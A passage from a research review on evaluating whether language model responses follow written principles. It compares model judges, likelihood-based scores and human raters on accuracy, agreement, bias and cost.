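| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 78.0 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.1 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 49.6 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Agreement between people | – | 81 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

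Llama-3-8B did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs, as one would expect if it was picking the more polished answer. The strongest judges of 2024 got most of these pairs right. On MT-Bench, those judges agreed with the human labels about as often as people agreed with each other, so a better judge might not score much higher there. The 100% for InstruSum comes from keeping only the pairs that all the annotators agreed on.

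The researchers also combined 25 open models with 15 protocols (ways of prompting a judge) to make 375 judges. The choice of model mattered more than the protocol. Across the 25 models, judges simply asked to name the better response were right 66.2% of the time, while those given the more elaborate prompts from three popular benchmarks scored between 59.4% and 64.8%. Seven of the protocols beat the plain request by a significant margin, but weaker models tended to gain the most. The protocol with the best average across the models ranked only seventh when each protocol was paired with its best model.

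### Scoring each principle on a scale

A judge can score a single response against each principle to assess whether it complied, which choosing between two responses doesn't show. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a response with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates it from 1 to 5 on every principle. If any rating is below 3, the model criticises and revises its response. Bell and colleagues argue that models are better at spotting violations in a finished response than at avoiding them while writing. They report that the method improves adherence and is particularly good at reducing rare but serious violations.

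Taking the lowest rating has an advantage over a single score for the whole response, since good marks on nine principles can't make up for a breach of the tenth. However, the model writes each rating as a single number, which discards the probabilities it gave to other ratings. Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.55 on "3" and 0.45 on "2". It will most likely write 3, and the response will pass, even though the probability-weighted average of 2.55 would have triggered a revision.

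In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this average is a better score than the most probable answer. They had four models rate or compare responses in several ways, and checked the results against human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When models rated single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the average raised accuracy on the RewardBench pairs from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

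Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable rating was the same for both responses in 17% of the pairs, and each tie counts as half right. The average picked the preferred response in 72% of those pairs, which accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, of the 4-point gain. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. The average therefore separates responses that would otherwise get the same rating, and rarely reverses the order of responses whose most probable ratings differ. That could be useful for judging borderline compliance, though Wang and colleagues tested general preferences, not adherence to a rule.

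Like Bai and colleagues, they also found that reasoning before the rating made the judge's distribution much narrower. GPT-4o's standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judges gave numerical scores and the researchers used the average, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But smaller models often needed the reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses directly.

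### Judging models against their developers' specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe at length how each company's models should behave. Since 2025, several groups have used model judges to check whether the models comply.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split three developers' documents into 118 statements and tested each with 20 prompts. The judge saw the statement with examples of good and bad responses, then answered true or false to whether the response followed it. When each company's model judged that company's own responses, the adherence rate was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, whose rules came from an older research chatbot called Sparrow. The researchers chose prompts to draw out a mix of compliant and non-compliant responses, so these figures don't estimate everyday compliance.

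An example from Ahmed and colleagues shows why a judge needs to separate compliance from quality. An OpenAI statement said that in an emergency the assistant should give a disclaimer and only generic advice. A user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool and asked for detailed resuscitation steps. Three models gave the steps, and every judge marked their responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the statement and say that the judges applied it too narrowly. But the verdicts look right as a measurement of whether the responses followed the written rule. A person asked which response was better would probably have preferred the one with the steps.

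Judges disagree more when principles conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a model had to sacrifice one value for another, such as a request for a business claim with no caveats. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged OpenAI models' responses against the full Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that is 0 at chance level and 1 when they always agree, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from judges reading the same principle differently.

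The method of combining judges' verdicts can change the result several-fold. Among the scenarios on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% by majority vote, but in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They turned 397 rules from company specifications, regulations and other documents into four test prompts each, ranging from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 rejudged some of the responses. Gemini and GPT-5.4 ranked the tested models identically, and their ranking differed from Claude's only in the order of two nearly tied models. But one model's overall compliance score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges.

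On OpenAI's strictest rules, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35.0% according to Claude, 22.5% according to Gemini and 42.5% according to GPT-5.4. On Anthropic's strictest rules, neither of the two Claude models exceeded 7.4% according to any judge. Part of that gap comes from differences between the companies' documents, since the Claude models failed about 19% of the tests based on OpenAI's. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare models and still give an unreliable compliance rate. Humans in this study checked which rules apply to an AI system and whether the extracted rules were faithful to the documents, but not whether the responses obeyed the rules.

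### Judges that prefer familiar text

Model judges may share some of the biases of likelihood scores. Liu and colleagues, citing Panickssery and colleagues (2024), list judges' preference for their own outputs as a known limitation. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested that judges prefer their own outputs because that text is more predictable to them. In their study, judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that had low perplexity for the judge, whether or not the judge had written it.

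If model judges score predictable text higher, they may mark down a compliant response for unusual wording, which also lowers its log-likelihood. This is a problem when validating a likelihood score against a model judge, since the two could agree because both score predictable text higher. Using a judge from a different model family would help only partly, as text that is predictable to one model is often predictable to others.

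Newer tests on specifications have found only small self-preference effects. Ahmed and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored their own responses slightly but consistently higher than other judges did. Most deviations from the average judge were within 0.05, and Gemini gave lenient scores to nearly every model.

Rhodes and Singer tested whether their Anthropic judge favoured Claude models by replacing it with a Google or OpenAI judge. If it had, Claude models' scores should have fallen relative to other models' after the switch. Three of the four relative changes were increases, and none of the four was larger than 0.045. GPT-5.4 also gave GPT-4o the lowest scores of the three judges. Neither study measured how predictable the responses were to the judge, so a general preference for predictable text remains possible.

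### How well people agree

Human labels are the usual standard for checking both judges and likelihood scores, but people don't always agree on whether a response followed a principle. Ahmed and colleagues asked three paid annotators to mark 60 responses as compliant or not with OpenAI's statements. They measured agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "compliant". The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, which are close to chance.

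The researchers attribute this to most of the responses being compliant. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of responses as compliant. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is only 0.11. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, but a low kappa still means that the annotators rarely picked out the same violations. Agreement between annotators and model judges was slightly higher, with average kappas of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.00 for the three annotators. Because the human labels are so inconsistent, these figures do little to validate the judges.

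People can agree almost perfectly on a narrower question. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) asked only whether a response delivered the requested content. A written guide explained how to label difficult cases, such as an answer of "not enough information" when that was one of the listed options. Glass labelled 450 examples, and a volunteer with 15 minutes of coaching independently labelled 150 of them. They agreed on 96.7% of those 150, with a kappa of 0.93.

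Some of the contrast with the 60 SpecEval responses comes from the mix of examples, since Glass and Miron deliberately included many non-compliant ones. Their model judge's unanimous labels agreed with the human labels on 92.0% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.84. When they reweighted the sample to match the full dataset, where nearly every response complies, agreement rose to 97.2% but kappa fell to 0.44.

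Detailed definitions don't always help people as much as they help models. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of three kinds of harmful content, including one of more than 300 lines for harassment. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the definitions to label the intent behind 392 conversations. The table shows how often the members of each group disagreed.

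| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed. People had often reacted to alarming words without working through the definition, or had put a conversation in a related category without considering the one in question. This suggests that models may apply a long rule more faithfully than people do. Even a unanimous verdict from models could be wrong, though, because models trained on similar text could make the same mistake.

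General preferences between responses cannot replace judgments based on principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined pairs of responses where judgments under a set of principles agreed on which was better. Llama-3 and Mistral, acting as annotators, chose the other response more than half the time.

Inconsistent labels also limit how well any score can appear to perform. Suppose that half of the responses comply, that each annotator gives the correct verdict 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators will then agree on about 75% of the responses (0.85² + 0.15²). A perfect measure of compliance would have an AUROC of 0.85 when checked against one annotator's labels, and 0.94 when checked against the majority vote of three. This calculation also assumes that every response has a correct verdict, which may not be true when a principle is vague or conflicts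 with another.

### Access and cost

This table compares what each method requires to check one response against one rule, assuming that the model being tested wrote the response.

| Method | Extra work | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | none | probabilities of the tokens the model wrote |
| Likelihood contrast | one scoring run without the rule | probabilities for supplied text |
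| Implicit reward | one scoring run by the reference model, after preference training | probabilities for supplied text |
| P(True) | one query with a one-token reply | probability of the reply |
| Model judge | one query, often with a written explanation | text only |
| Human rating | a few minutes of reading per annotator | text only |

The probability methods often can't be used on leading closed models, because OpenAI's reasoning models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude don't return token probabilities. Constitutional AI's labels and Wang and colleagues' average also can't be computed directly when such a model is the judge, since both use the judge's token probabilities.

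Asking the judge several times gives an estimate of the missing probability. Glass and Miron had the open model LongCat-2.0 label each of 4.2 million examples five times. A single pass marked about 3% of the examples as non-compliant, but all five passes marked only 1.28% that way. The agreement rates they report imply that a second pass would repeat roughly 70% of the first one's non-compliant labels, so a single verdict is unreliable for flagging rare violations. If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, the probability of the verdict token, where available, provides much the same information as many repeated passes.

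Model judges are cheap enough that cost is seldom a reason to prefer likelihood scores. At 2025 prices, Ahmed and colleagues estimated that having three models judge 2,360 responses each cost $24.76 in total, or about 0.35 cents per verdict. About three quarters of that was for the judges' written output, at an assumed 500 tokens per verdict. A one-letter verdict would cost less than 0.1 cents. So would a scoring run for the likelihood contrast at the same prices, since both mostly involve reading the response. Ahmed and colleagues paid their human annotators an average of $14.33 an hour. At that rate, a human verdict that takes two minutes costs about 48 cents, well over a hundred times as much as a model's.

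The contrast needs a scoring run for each rule. A judge can rate compliance with every rule in one query, as in Reflect, but ratings made together may influence each other.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores the same responses against written principles using likelihoods, a model judge and human raters. The closest experiments each lack part of this comparison. Heo and colleagues used rules that a program can check. Zhou and Li took their labels from language models, which had written each request to suit one of the responses. Nguyen and colleagues compared a likelihood contrast with an outside judge, but on solutions to mathematics problems, and with an answer key instead of human raters.

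The 60 responses with human labels from SpecEval would be too few for this. If about 10% of them broke a rule, only six would be violations, and an AUROC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.1. With 200 compliant and 200 non-compliant responses, the standard error would be under 0.03. Three annotators per response, at two minutes each and the same hourly pay, would cost just under $600. The responses would have to come from an open model so that the researchers could compute all four scores. The two groups would also need to cover the same principles and be matched for length, since otherwise differences in principle or length could make a score appear to detect compliance.
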